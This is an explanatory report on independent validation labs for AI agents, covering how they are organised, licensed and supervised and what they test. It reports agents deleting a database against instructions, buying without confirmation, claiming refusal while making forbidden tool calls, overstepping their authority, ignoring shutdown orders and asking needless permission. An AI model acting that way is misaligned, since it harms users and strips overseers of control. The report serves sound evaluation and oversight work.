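# Independent validation labs for AI agents: how they are organised, what they test and how they stay independent of developers

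## What a validation lab for AI agents is and why people want one

A validation lab for AI agents is an organisation, separate from the company that builds an agent, that tests the agent against stated claims or requirements. It reports its findings to people outside that company, such as regulators, insurers, the public and businesses considering using the agent. No institution yet does the whole job, but nonprofit evaluators such as METR, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and commercial testing firms each do part of it. California and Connecticut now also provide for independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are outside assessors with an official designation or approval.

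Interest in validation labs for AI agents rose sharply in 2026. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) attributes the latest calls for outside checks to a spate of incidents in which AI agents got into systems without permission, including the model repository Hugging Face.

### How an agent differs from a chatbot

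An AI agent is an AI model joined to software, called a scaffold, that lets it plan, use tools and act over many steps with limited human direction. The scaffold supplies the model's tools, memory, permissions and instructions. For example, when a passenger asks an airline's customer-service agent to cancel one leg of a trip, the agent looks up her booking, checks the fare rules, asks her to verify her identity, cancels the flight and sends a refund. A chatbot using the same model could only tell her the rules.

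The line between the two is not sharp. *Validity Is What You Need* (Benthall and Clark, 2025) sets out five definitions of agentic AI, including its own. One of them, taken from OpenAI researchers, treats being agentic as a matter of degree, based on how complex the goal and surroundings are, how well the system adapts, and how little supervision it gets. Testing still changes a good deal as systems become more agentic.

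The first problem is that errors accumulate over long tasks. Benthall and Clark calculate that an agent that gets each step right nine times in ten will get four steps in a row right only about 66 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Over twenty steps, the figure drops to 12 per cent. This is a rough guide, because it assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects one, and real agents do sometimes catch their own mistakes. Still, it shows why a good score on single questions is weak evidence of how an agent will perform on a long task.

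An agent's mistakes also take effect at once. If a chatbot misstates an airline's refund rules, the passenger can check the answer, but an agent that misreads the same rules has already moved the money. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects real cases. The software company Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database although its instructions forbade it, and OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. In the paper's own tests of simulated airline service, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. A tester therefore has to look beyond the agent's closing message and check which records it changed and in what order, including whether it checked the passenger's identity before changing the booking.

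One successful demonstration in front of the airline's managers is very weak evidence that an agent is reliable, because the same agent can fail the same task on another run. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. They ran every task five times and turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' output wherever the provider allowed it, but results still varied from run to run. They score consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes out of five give 1, and so do five failures, because the formula measures repeatability and not skill. Three successes out of five give 0.04. Consistency was low for all the models. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) examines three possible sources of such variation: chance in the model's output or its environment, instructions that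 can be read in more than one way, and changes in the agent's plan between runs.

Guidance for testers does not yet fully cover agents. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government bodies, excludes agent tests because they raise extra questions about reliability, scaffold design and the sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which a test runs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that tools give attackers new ways to attack, and that some behaviour emerges only when agents plan over many steps or interact with one another.

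### Evaluation, verification, validation, audit

People in this field do not agree on what to call their work. Bogen (2025) warned in *Assessing AI* that the terms auditing, evaluation, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and assurance had become interchangeable in practice and risked losing their meaning. The differences matter to anyone who relies on a result, as the airline example shows.

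Suppose the company that sells the agent claims that it handles refunds correctly 98 per cent of the time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation as any activity that measures or characterises a system or the organisation behind it, such as running 500 trial conversations and counting the errors. Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true, in this case whether the seller's own test produced the 98 per cent figure. The paper uses "assessment" for either or both. An audit is more systematic: a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims to assure others that its information is accurate or that it meets a standard. An auditor of the seller might ask who approves updates to the agent and what happens to complaints. Certification is a statement that a product, system or organisation meets a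 standard. Accreditation is an authoritative body's finding that an assessor, such as a lab, is competent and impartial for named kinds of work.

"Validation" is the least consistently used of these words. In the standard ISO/IEC 17029, ISO (2019) distinguishes it from verification by the kind of claim. Verification confirms that a claim is truthfully stated, while validation confirms that it is plausible for an intended future use. For the airline, validation would mean confirming that the agent can plausibly handle the airline's passengers under its fare rules next summer. The Singapore Consensus uses the word for checking a system against its specifications before release. Kalkar and colleagues use "validation institutions" for bodies that test the testing methods. "Validation lab" has no settled meaning, and most authors write of third-party evaluators, auditors, assessors or IVOs. Here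 it covers any body outside the developer that tests agents against stated claims or requirements and reports the outcome, whether the claim concerns a past test or a future use.

An assessment is first-party if the developer checks its own product, second-party if someone with a stake in the product checks it, usually the buyer, and third-party if the assessor is independent of both. ISO lets validation and verification bodies work in any of these three positions, so the terms "validation" and "verification" don't guarantee that an outsider did the checking. The law mostly doesn't guarantee it either. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, of which 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party. Some provisions offer a choice and are counted in both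 groups.

Even the word "independent" can be interpreted loosely. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) cites a UK government toolkit that calls for testing by people "independent from the AI project team" but doesn't specify how independent they must be, so a colleague from another department might qualify. The paper proposes grading independence instead of simply declaring it.

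### Why the developer's own tests fall short

At a 2024 workshop, Rumman Chowdhury, then head of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, said that in standard practice "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves" (Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024). The Kalkar paper, which Chowdhury co-wrote two years later, attributes much of the problem to who holds the information. A serious test needs data, logs and access to the model, and for the leading models the developer holds most of these. Outsiders come in when the developer invites or hires them, so the developer largely decides who does the testing, what they test, who pays, how long they have and which findings are published.

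The people affected by AI systems have far less say over them than developers do. Brundage and colleagues point to users, insurers, investors and policymakers, who are exposed to the benefits and risks of systems they can hardly scrutinise. When developers do allow scrutiny, they typically use one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see.

Brundage and colleagues give two reasons why a developer's good faith would not solve this problem. First, a close-knit team shares blind spots, and no company can foresee every way in which strangers will use its product. Second, the company judging whether the product is safe to release is also racing to release it, and its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow a test or sign off early. As evidence that outsiders help, Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release testing by UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and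 Innovation, which found safety problems that developers then fixed. This is decent evidence that outside testers find real faults, but it does not show how many of those faults the developers' own staff would have caught anyway.

Deployers, the organisations that use agents built by others, have a more commercial reason to want a lab. An airline cannot easily investigate a frontier model, and a shared outside assessment would spare each buyer from repeating the same work. Brundage and colleagues add that an independent report could later help a buyer show, in court if necessary, that it took reasonable care. They also expect such reports to help buyers distinguish careful developers from careless ones. Without credible checks, a careless developer can make the same promises as a careful one without paying for the same precautions.

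Developers accept outside testing but frame it more narrowly. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, presents third-party assessment as a way to confirm safety claims, add methodological independence and supplement a company's expertise, "where appropriate". If the company judges what is appropriate, it keeps the control that critics object to. A better objection, which Brundage and colleagues largely concede, is that an outsider without inside information may be perfectly independent and still miss the main risks. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI partly addressed this objection by promising embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within the company with access close to an employee's. That autumn, Huo (2026) reported for NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that questions remained about the state of the science and the field's independence.

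### Two customers with different questions

A lab also has to know what each customer wants to find out. Some customers, most obviously governments, worry about severe harm from the most capable, or "frontier", models. An agent might carry out a cyberattack, help someone make a biological weapon or escape its operators' control. These customers want to know the most a system could do, so the tester tries to get the best performance it can from the system. UK AISI says independent evaluations provide a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities.

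The airline, by contrast, needs to know whether one particular agent, with its particular tools and permissions, is fit for one particular job. To find out, the tester has to observe the agent's ordinary performance, including when it performs badly. How reliable the agent must be depends on the job. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its work, but unacceptable when it acts alone.

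Answers to the first question do not carry over to the second. Benthall and Clark doubt that any amount of general performance could validate a specific company's agent. The model's training data will not normally include the company's private procedures, the supplier can change the model later, and the supplier's assurances are not specific to the buyer's needs. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) similarly argue in *The Law of Evaluation* that fixed benchmarks, internal demonstrations and short tests reveal little about performance in real use. Research on the alternative is still at an early stage. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) tried a third-party assurance method on a firm's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing resources. The method found problems specific to each tool, but they acknowledge that two trials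 and six expert interviews are early evidence.

Kalkar and colleagues argue that the institutions now taking shape favour developers. In their view, current designs fail to separate whom to evaluate from whose decisions the evidence should support. They point to a draft bill from Anthropic under which government would act only on a finding of imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Wrongly rejecting a job applicant or mishandling a benefits claim would not meet that threshold. Yet in one survey they cite, 91 per cent of North American respondents said that their organisations used AI in at least one business function. Kalkar and colleagues fear that the field will be "highly capable of answering developers' questions" but of little use to everyone else.

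Their own survey of eight US laws and proposals partly supports their view. Three of the eight focus on catastrophic risk, and the two it labels mandatory apply only to large frontier developers. Connecticut's pilot scheme, however, covers whole AI systems and harms that the state defines.

Brundage and colleagues nevertheless make a serious case for starting with frontier models. Developers at the top of the supply chain set a model's basic abilities and behaviour, which thousands of products may inherit, so one improvement there spreads widely. The newest models are also the least understood. In their view, an audit of a company that builds on a model is fully credible only if someone has audited the model itself. They call for sector-specific checks in addition to these audits.

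The last of those arguments is weaker than it seems, because a lab can count wrong refunds in a copy of the airline's booking system without knowing how the developer trained the model. But it does need the developer's help to learn whether the model has a hidden weakness, or whether next month's update will behave the same way. Kalkar and colleagues observe that one model may both screen job applicants and draft emails, and that only the screening may warrant an outside check. They would tie every finding to an evaluation boundary: the exact version, tools, permissions, users and setting to which a test result applies. The two camps differ mainly over what to build first. Both papers come largely from people whose organisations assess AI or promote its assessment, so neither camp is disinterested.

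Whichever customer a lab serves, its founders have to decide how to organise it and who will vouch for its competence. They also have to decide which agents it will test, for which risks and in which settings; how it can stay independent of developers when it may need access, money and tools from them; and what regulators, insurers and buyers should do with its results.

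## How a lab is organised, licensed and supervised

Organisations that test AI agents take roughly four forms: government institutes, nonprofit evaluators, national or commercial test laboratories, and networks that divide the work among several members. The form determines who can give a lab orders, what the lab can ask of a developer and where its judgement is most likely to be compromised.

| Form | Examples | Legal status | Mandate | Powers | Main weakness |
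|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | UK AISI, CAISI | Part of a government department or agency | Testing the most capable models and advising government | Access by agreement with developers | Dependence on developers' cooperation and on political support |
| Nonprofit evaluator | METR | Private nonprofit | Research and testing of its own choosing | Access by agreement with developers | Closeness to the developers in a small field |
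| National or commercial test laboratory | LNE, Accenture | State-owned body or private company | Whatever the client orders | Rights under the client's contract | Clients who are also the parties under test |
| Network of labs | INESIA, the proposed US health AI labs | Agreement among separate bodies | Shared methods, data and workload | Those of its members | Members with a stake in the products they test |

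UK AISI belongs to Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement agency. Both can work with classified information on weapons and cyberattacks, which few private labs can obtain. But the British government ruled out making its institute a regulator when it founded it in 2023, and both institutes have relied on agreements with developers to see unreleased models. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) described the US federal process as voluntary and reported that the White House wanted the industry to find ways to police itself. Governments can also change their institutes' priorities. Both institutes had "safety" in their names until 2025, when the British government shifted its institute's focus towards security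 and the US government shifted CAISI's towards standards and innovation.

Two federal proposals from the summer of 2026 would move the American government from testing towards licensing. Under a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, CAISI would license IVOs to audit frontier models twice a year. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in July, would make the Department of Commerce responsible for licensing. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a body that decides who may evaluate should not carry out evaluations itself, because of the conflict of interest. On that principle, CAISI would have to stop its own testing before it began licensing other testers.

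METR, a nonprofit, picks its own research questions and, by its own account, takes no money from frontier developers. It has no authority over anyone. In an undated clarification, METR wrote that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. It was looking for people to help it run evaluations, or to help governments and other auditors use test protocols it designs. In 2026, however, it did work close to an auditor's when it investigated the OpenAI incident at Hugging Face. Curi found that some White House officials and AI executives regard the existing evaluation groups as too closely tied to the leading developers.

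LNE, France's national metrology and testing laboratory, is a state-owned body that sells tests and certificates to industry. It has worked on AI since 2008 and reports more than 1,500 evaluations, in fields such as medicine, defence and autonomous vehicles. It can run a robot through millions of simulated variations, surround it with a virtual scene on a 300-degree screen, or test it in a climate chamber. Few nonprofits could afford such equipment. But most of the products LNE lists are devices or speech and image systems, so its record is weaker evidence that it can test agents that act through software.

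LNE also sells training, help with the EU's AI Act and advice to clients on designing their own evaluations. Kalkar and colleagues would bar IVOs from selling advice or repairs to the companies they assess, much as American law stops financial auditors from selling certain other services to audit clients. Otherwise, a lab that helped a supplier design its refund test could end up judging its own work. Such a ban would hurt consulting firms most, because advice is a large part of what they sell, but these firms can also assemble large evaluation teams quickly. Anthropic has partnered with the consulting company Accenture to create a full evaluation practice, and the defence contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for its clients.

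### The health AI network that did not happen

A network can bring together skills that no single lab has. INESIA, France's national institute for evaluating and securing AI, is one such network. Two government offices lead it, and LNE coordinates the technical work with the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria and a state centre of digital expertise.

*A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories*, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in December 2023 by Nigam Shah, John Halamka and colleagues, proposed shared labs to test health care AI in the United States. Many hospitals cannot test an algorithm properly, and an algorithm that works well on one hospital's patients may fail on another's. A public-private partnership would support the labs, which would test products by common methods and produce reports for hospitals across the country. Two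 federal officials co-wrote the paper, one from the Food and Drug Administration and one from the office that oversees health information technology. The Coalition for Health AI, a group of hospitals and technology companies, set out to certify the labs.

The plan created a conflict of interest because the coalition's members included Mayo Clinic, Duke, Stanford, Google and Microsoft, all of which build health AI or have a commercial interest in it. Republican members of Congress objected in 2024 that large incumbents would gain influence over which products reached the market, and smaller companies feared having to show their products to competitors. The coalition responded that autumn with a draft certification scheme, based partly on the international standard for testing laboratories, that would require labs to disclose their conflicts of interest with developers. A start-up would then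 have known if its tester had a stake in a rival, but could still have lacked an alternative lab with the same patient records.

The national network did not take shape as proposed. Both federal co-authors left government in early 2025. Later that year the coalition and the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on how hospitals should use AI, with a voluntary certification to follow. This approach covers how hospitals choose and monitor their tools but does not settle who tests the tools. The organisations with the best data for testing also had the most to gain from the results. A lab for AI agents will face the same problem wherever airlines, banks or developers own the useful data.

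### Who does what inside the lab

Whatever its legal form, a lab needs to separate the jobs of designing a test, running it, reviewing it and signing the report. This applies, for example, to a test of the supplier's claim that its airline agent handles 98 per cent of refunds correctly.

The designer turns that claim into a plan that specifies the agent's version, the fare rules, the number of trial bookings and what will count as an error. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the lab record this plan before testing begins and justify any later change. Without a fixed plan, a tester who dislikes a result can quietly change what counts as an error. The report would also distinguish the results of planned tests from anything the testers found while exploring.

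Engineers then build a copy of the booking system, run the trials and keep the logs, including logs of runs that crashed. A reviewer who took no part in the testing checks a sample of the logs against the scores. This check should catch, for example, a scoring program that passed every refund of the right amount, even when the agent had never confirmed the passenger's identity. Finally, the report is signed by someone with the authority to refuse. California's new law on AI auditors requires the auditor to give the client a report with a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law's rules.

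ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, requires a lab to authorise particular people to develop methods, analyse results and release reports. ISO/IEC 17029, the standard for validation and verification bodies, goes further and requires a reviewer who did not carry out the work. A lab with five staff will struggle to meet this requirement unless it brings in outside reviewers. Kalkar and colleagues would let small IVOs meet quality requirements with detailed protocols and conflict-of-interest declarations instead of a compliance department. They would also allow several organisations to work as a consortium if one of them remained accountable for the whole.

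### What the standards ask of a laboratory

The ISO/IEC 17025 standard applies to laboratories of every kind, from those measuring lead in drinking water to those testing software. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, sends assessors to examine a lab against the standard and lists the kinds of test it found the lab competent to perform. Accreditation covers only those kinds of test, so a lab accredited to test firewalls is not accredited to test an airline's AI agents on that basis.

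The standard has four main requirements. The lab must show that its staff are competent for their tasks. It must identify threats to its impartiality and deal with them. It must use methods suited to the purpose, and validate any that it invents or substantially changes. Validation means gathering evidence that the method measures what the client needs to know. The lab must also evaluate the uncertainty of its measurements. If the airline agent handled 490 of 500 trial refunds correctly, its score is 98 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 96.4 to 98.9 per cent. That interval assumes that the trials were independent and resembled real bookings.

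Method validation is the hardest of these demands for agent testing. A lab can easily count wrong refunds once everyone agrees on the fare rules, but there is no agreed way to measure whether an agent would conceal its intentions. Accreditation doesn't establish that a lab is independent of the developer, because a developer's in-house lab can also seek it.

ISO/IEC 42006, by contrast, sets requirements for the bodies that certify AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. These systems are the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation manages its use or development of AI. The airline might learn from a certificate that its supplier assesses risks before each update and has a procedure for complaints, but not how often the agent sends money to the wrong person. Buyers can easily confuse management certificates with product tests, especially as LNE and others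 offer both.

Proficiency testing directly checks whether a lab gets the right answers. A provider sends the same item to many labs, which test it by their usual methods without knowing the reference value. The provider commonly scores each lab with the formula z = (x − X) / σ, where x is the lab's result, X is the reference value and σ is the spread the provider considers acceptable. By convention, a z between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and a z above 3 or below −3 calls for action. ISO/IEC 17043 sets requirements for providers' competence, impartiality and consistent operation.

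For agents, the provider could send ten labs a frozen airline agent with a known error rate of 6 per cent and set σ at 2 percentage points. A lab that reported 13 per cent would score 3.5 and would have to find out why. Agents vary from run to run, which produces a standard error of about 1.1 points with 500 trials per lab, so a much smaller σ would fail careful labs by chance. Kalkar and colleagues recommend proficiency tests for individual evaluators, hidden among routine cases where feasible. An evaluator who knows about a test may work more carefully than usual.

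### A lab that tests and a national body that checks

Accreditors visit labs only periodically. Supervision is much closer under the Common Criteria, a computer security system published as ISO/IEC 15408. Governments use it to evaluate products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems, and about thirty countries recognise one another's certificates within agreed limits.

The vendor first writes a security target, which identifies the exact product and configuration, the threats it should withstand and the protections the vendor claims it has. For common products, governments or technical communities publish a standard set of requirements, called a protection profile, so that vendors' claims about different firewalls, for example, can be compared. The vendor then hires a laboratory that the national scheme has approved. The laboratory studies the design documents, tests the security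 functions and tries to break them. How thoroughly it does this depends on the level of assurance the vendor seeks.

The laboratory cannot issue the certificate itself, so it sends a detailed technical report to a national certification body, such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. Officials there can question the evidence and demand more work before issuing the certificate. They publish their own report with it, while the laboratory's technical report usually stays confidential.

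An airline agent could go through similar steps. Its supplier would state the agent's version, tools, permissions and claims, a licensed lab would test them, and a public body would review the lab's evidence. That review makes it harder for a lab to please the supplier by being lenient, although the supplier still chooses and pays the lab. Updates would be harder to handle. A Common Criteria certificate applies to a particular version, and the schemes have procedures for deciding whether a later change is minor. A firewall's engineers can often say which functions a patch affects, but a new model inside an agent may change its behaviour anywhere, so nearly every model update would need fresh tests. The public body would also need reviewers skilled enough to challenge the lab's findings, and they would come from the same small pool as the lab's staff.

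### Who admits labs and who removes them

California has gone furthest in setting up public supervision. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that make the state's Government Operations Agency responsible for designating expert bodies as IVOs and, separately, for registering AI auditors in general.

Senate Bill 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, admission criteria and procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. It sets no date for the first designation. Applicants will have to submit their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether they can assess risks, employ people with enough technical expertise, manage conflicts of interest and stay free of the assessed party's control. Grounds for suspension or removal include misrepresentation,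 poor documentation, failure to follow appropriate standards and lapses in cybersecurity.

The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 as a voluntary framework, so no developer or deployer has to hire an IVO. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that earlier versions of the bill were much stronger. One had the Attorney General designate private bodies for renewable three-year terms to certify AI models and applications. A developer whose certified product caused injury could have relied on a legal presumption that it had taken reasonable care. A later version gave supervision to a new state commission. Legislators eventually dropped the certification scheme, the presumption and the commission. In a California Senate press release, the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, presented the result as a landmark.

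Assembly Bill 1405 is closer to a licence to trade. According to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit. They must pay an annual fee, supply information about themselves and follow independence rules. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. Licensed accountants can qualify for exemption from some of the rules, and their own professional board investigates complaints against them.

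Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that both laws use the word "covered" only for checks on the internal controls and other arrangements that an organisation must have in place to comply with Californian law. A lab that counts wrong refunds because an airline wants to know how many there are probably falls outside that definition and could operate without registering. The agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on supervision under the July 2025 version of the bill, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

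Ohio's House Bill 628 resembles the early Californian design. The Attorney General would license IVOs for named risks and, where relevant, named parts of the AI market (Maisva, 2026, *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis*). If an applicant's plan dealt adequately with two of five risks, the licence would cover those two. Verified products would gain some protection from lawsuits. Seeking a licence or verification would be voluntary.

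The removal rules in Ohio's bill are much harsher than California's. The Attorney General would have to revoke a licence if the IVO's plan proved misleading, if the IVO lost its independence from the AI industry, if new technology made its methods obsolete, or if a verified product caused a material harm of the type the IVO was licensed to prevent. This last rule gives a lab a strong reason to be careful, but it applies even if the lab made no mistake. A lab that had verified a hundred agents competently could lose its licence over one very unlikely failure, and might respond by refusing to test anything risky. The bill would let the Attorney General give an IVO a chance to fix the problem first when the public interest requires it. California's listed grounds concern the lab's own conduct, which is fairer to the lab but offers less comfort to someone an approved agent has harmed.

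The Ohio bill has stalled. Representative Ty Mathews introduced it in December 2025, and the committee record in the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* (2026) lists three hearings in March 2026 and none in the following months. In November, Trau's *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (2026) reported that lawmakers would probably miss their December deadline for AI rules in general. A bill lapses if it has not passed when the legislative session ends, and its supporters have to start again.

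Connecticut's pilot, enacted in May 2026, allows its Department of Consumer Protection to approve up to five IVOs. Unlike California, which is preparing to approve labs but does not require anyone to hire them, Illinois will require annual audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The Illinois law names no body to approve the auditors and says only that they must be competent and financially independent.

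Private accreditation has arrived sooner. On 25 August 2026, CREST, a nonprofit that accredits cybersecurity companies, launched a scheme for firms that test AI systems. CREST assesses a firm's expertise, staff, methods, tools, quality controls and the evidence behind its conclusions (Tarre, 2026, *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*). Applicants must already hold CREST's accreditation for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) or apply for both together. The scheme suits agents fairly well because testing has to cover the whole system, including its tools, memory and any other systems its output affects. For the airline, that would mean the booking system and payment service as well as the model. The scheme covers only security, though, and a secure agent can still misread the fare rules. CREST also drew up the standard with the industry, at the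 request of its own members, who are among the firms it will accredit.

### Inspection, and the case for waiting

A lab with excellent credentials can still do poor work, and the designating body can't detect this from registration and annual reports unless someone reopens finished tests. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the body do so regularly, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does with the audits of American listed companies. Inspectors would examine some engagements at random, along with those that had the highest stakes or had drawn credible complaints. In the airline case, an inspector might rescore fifty of the 500 trial refunds and check whether the report's conclusion followed from them.

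Each inspection would end in one of three decisions: accepted, accepted with specified corrections, or materially deficient. The lab would have to correct minor faults by a deadline. If the evidence did not support a conclusion, the lab would have to redo the analysis or run more tests at its own expense. Serious or repeated failures would bar it from new assignments and trigger a review of its designation, which the supervisor could revoke. These graded responses would let the supervisor act on faults without closing the lab. Ohio's bill gives its Attorney General less room to do this.

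Critics argue that all this is premature. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both Californian laws, arguing that the state was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing. A 2025 California Assembly analysis of AB 1405 had already recorded a similar concern from the association, that the industry was still young and audits were costly. The association speaks for companies that might have to pay for audits, but some people who want outside testing share its concern about timing. Kalkar and colleagues concede that neither the standards nor the institutions for judging evaluators and their methods exist yet. They add that skill in applying a method does not prove that the method supports the conclusion. An accreditor could therefore approve a lab that correctly follows a method too weak to support its findings.

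The consultancy PUBLIC reviewed eleven accreditation schemes in five sectors for Ofcom, the British communications regulator. Its *Ofcom Tech Accreditation Landscape* (2023) found that third-party schemes inspired high confidence but adapted slowly, and that mature schemes did not always suit new technology, even in the same industry. It also found that long reviews delayed AI schemes, which soon needed revising again. The review was based on seven weeks of desk research, so these findings are sensible observations more than measured effects.

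Kalkar and colleagues answer the objection by proposing to phase in the requirements. At first, a supervisor would judge only technical skill, knowledge of the relevant field and documented quality management, which it can already check. Designation would cover defined categories of work, so an IVO approved to assess AI tutors in classrooms could not automatically assess a company's cyber tools. The lab would have to disclose when no reliable method existed for a question. Meanwhile, separate research bodies would study which methods work, and using validated methods would become a condition of designation as they emerged.

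This is a better plan than waiting, because firms are already selling agent tests and buyers have little way to tell good tests from bad ones. Its weakness is that, in the early years, buyers who see the word "designated" may assume that the state has approved the test, when it has only checked the testers. Kalkar and colleagues also tie the stricter requirements to progress in research rather than a date, so a provisional system could last a long time. Labs designated on their credentials would have little reason to speed up the introduction of tests they might fail.

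Approving labs separately for each type of test, as ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation already does, would reduce that risk. An accreditor could approve a lab now to count an agent's wrong refunds in a simulated booking system, because anyone can check the refunds against the fare rules. It could withhold approval for tests of resistance to shutdown until someone had shown that they predict what agents do outside the laboratory.

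## What the lab tests

Suppose the airline lets its agent read customers' emails and pay refunds of up to $300 without asking anyone. A lab could test it in three ways, and the same model can pass one test and fail another. The lab could test the model alone, by typing in questions and reading the answers. It could test the agent, meaning the model with its scaffold, tools and permissions, in an invented booking system. Or it could test the agent as this airline will run it, with the airline's own fare rules, inbox and refund supervisors.

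### One model, different results

Giving a model tools can change how it behaves. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models matching harmful requests, first in plain chat and then with tools, such as one for sending wire transfers. Depending on the model, 10 to 52 per cent of the requests it had refused in chat led to a forbidden tool call once it had tools.

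Those models dated from 2024 and 2025, but *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found a similar gap in six stronger ones, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One model replied that it had to follow data protection rules while it was requesting the protected clinical data. Even when instructed to check that each action was authorised, the models refused in words but made a forbidden tool call in 219 runs. An airline agent might write "I can't refund you until you confirm your identity" after sending the money.

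The scaffold also affects the results. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 286 tasks in three scaffolds and recorded how often it did something the user had not authorised. The rates were 13.5, 14.0 and 18.9 per cent. A buyer with a limit of 15 per cent would accept the model in two scaffolds and reject it in the third.

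Results also vary with the setting. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) interrupted models partway through a task with an order to stop. The open model Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 0.9 per cent of trials when fixing software bugs, but in 11.7 per cent when working at a computer's command line. The two sets of tasks used different scaffolds, so the kind of work may not explain the whole gap, but an airline still could not safely rely on the lower figure.

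### Writing down the boundary

Because results depend on so many details, a lab has to record exactly what it tested. Kalkar and colleagues list six kinds of information that belong in the evaluation boundary. For the refund agent, the record might look like this:

| What the boundary records | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| System and version | Exact model version, scaffold version and written instructions; links to the booking system and payment service |
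| Purpose and setting | Refund requests by email, in English, for the airline's own tickets; no group bookings or injury claims |
| People and authority | Passengers write in; the agent decides claims up to $300; two supervisors decide larger ones |
| Data and tools | Inbox, booking records, fare rules in force on 1 March, one tool for paying refunds |
| Controls | The payment service rejects any single payment above $300; supervisors can order a stop; the system logs every action |
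| Exclusions | Other languages, phone calls, emails written by customers' own AI agents, the model's ability to help with cyberattacks or weapons |

The last row matters as much as the others because the airline cannot stop customers from using AI agents to write their emails, so it needs to know that nobody has tested that case. Kalkar and colleagues would attach each finding to a defined service or decision process, never to a developer, a family of models or a brand. A supplier could then advertise that this refund agent had passed, but not that its agents in general were safe.

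### Doing the job and staying within authority

Tests of task success and consistency measure whether the agent does its work correctly every time. The lab sends the agent realistic emails and inspects the booking and payment records. The agent fails if it pays the wrong amount, rejects a valid claim or handles the same email differently on another run.

Rabanser and colleagues also reworded each request in five ways and made tools fail at random. Most models coped well with faulty tools, but many did worse when the wording changed. This should worry an airline, because passengers describe a cancelled flight in different ways. A lab also has to check that its answer key is correct. An earlier review had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a widely used set of customer-service tests, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

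An airline's agent can get every refund right and still do things nobody asked it to do, because its permissions (what the software lets it do) can extend beyond its authority (what the airline has asked it to do). To test whether agents stay within their authority, Zhang and colleagues wrote a short contract for each task, setting out the instruction, what would count as finishing, and which actions would go beyond the instruction. They left those actions technically possible so that the test could show whether the agent would hold back by itself.

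Across 6,864 runs with four models, agents exceeded their authority 19.2 per cent of the time. The rate was almost the same, 19.1 per cent, in runs where the agent finished its task, so a high success score is little evidence of restraint. In matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures led agents to overstep more often than malicious instructions did (23.5 against 17.6 per cent). Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped less often, though this may be partly because they tend to ask when the limits are easier to see.

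A lab should also penalise needless questions, because a refund agent that refers every $20 claim to a supervisor saves the airline very little. Users seem to complain less about needless questions than about overreach. Of the failures users reported in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 7.5 per cent involved an agent going beyond its task, 4.2 per cent involved an agent taking a consequential step without asking, and 1.2 per cent involved unnecessary requests for permission.

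*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) warns that if testers spell out the agent's limits in the prompt, the agent only has to check its actions against a list, rather than work out what the user would want. The lab should therefore test the agent with the instructions the airline will actually give it.

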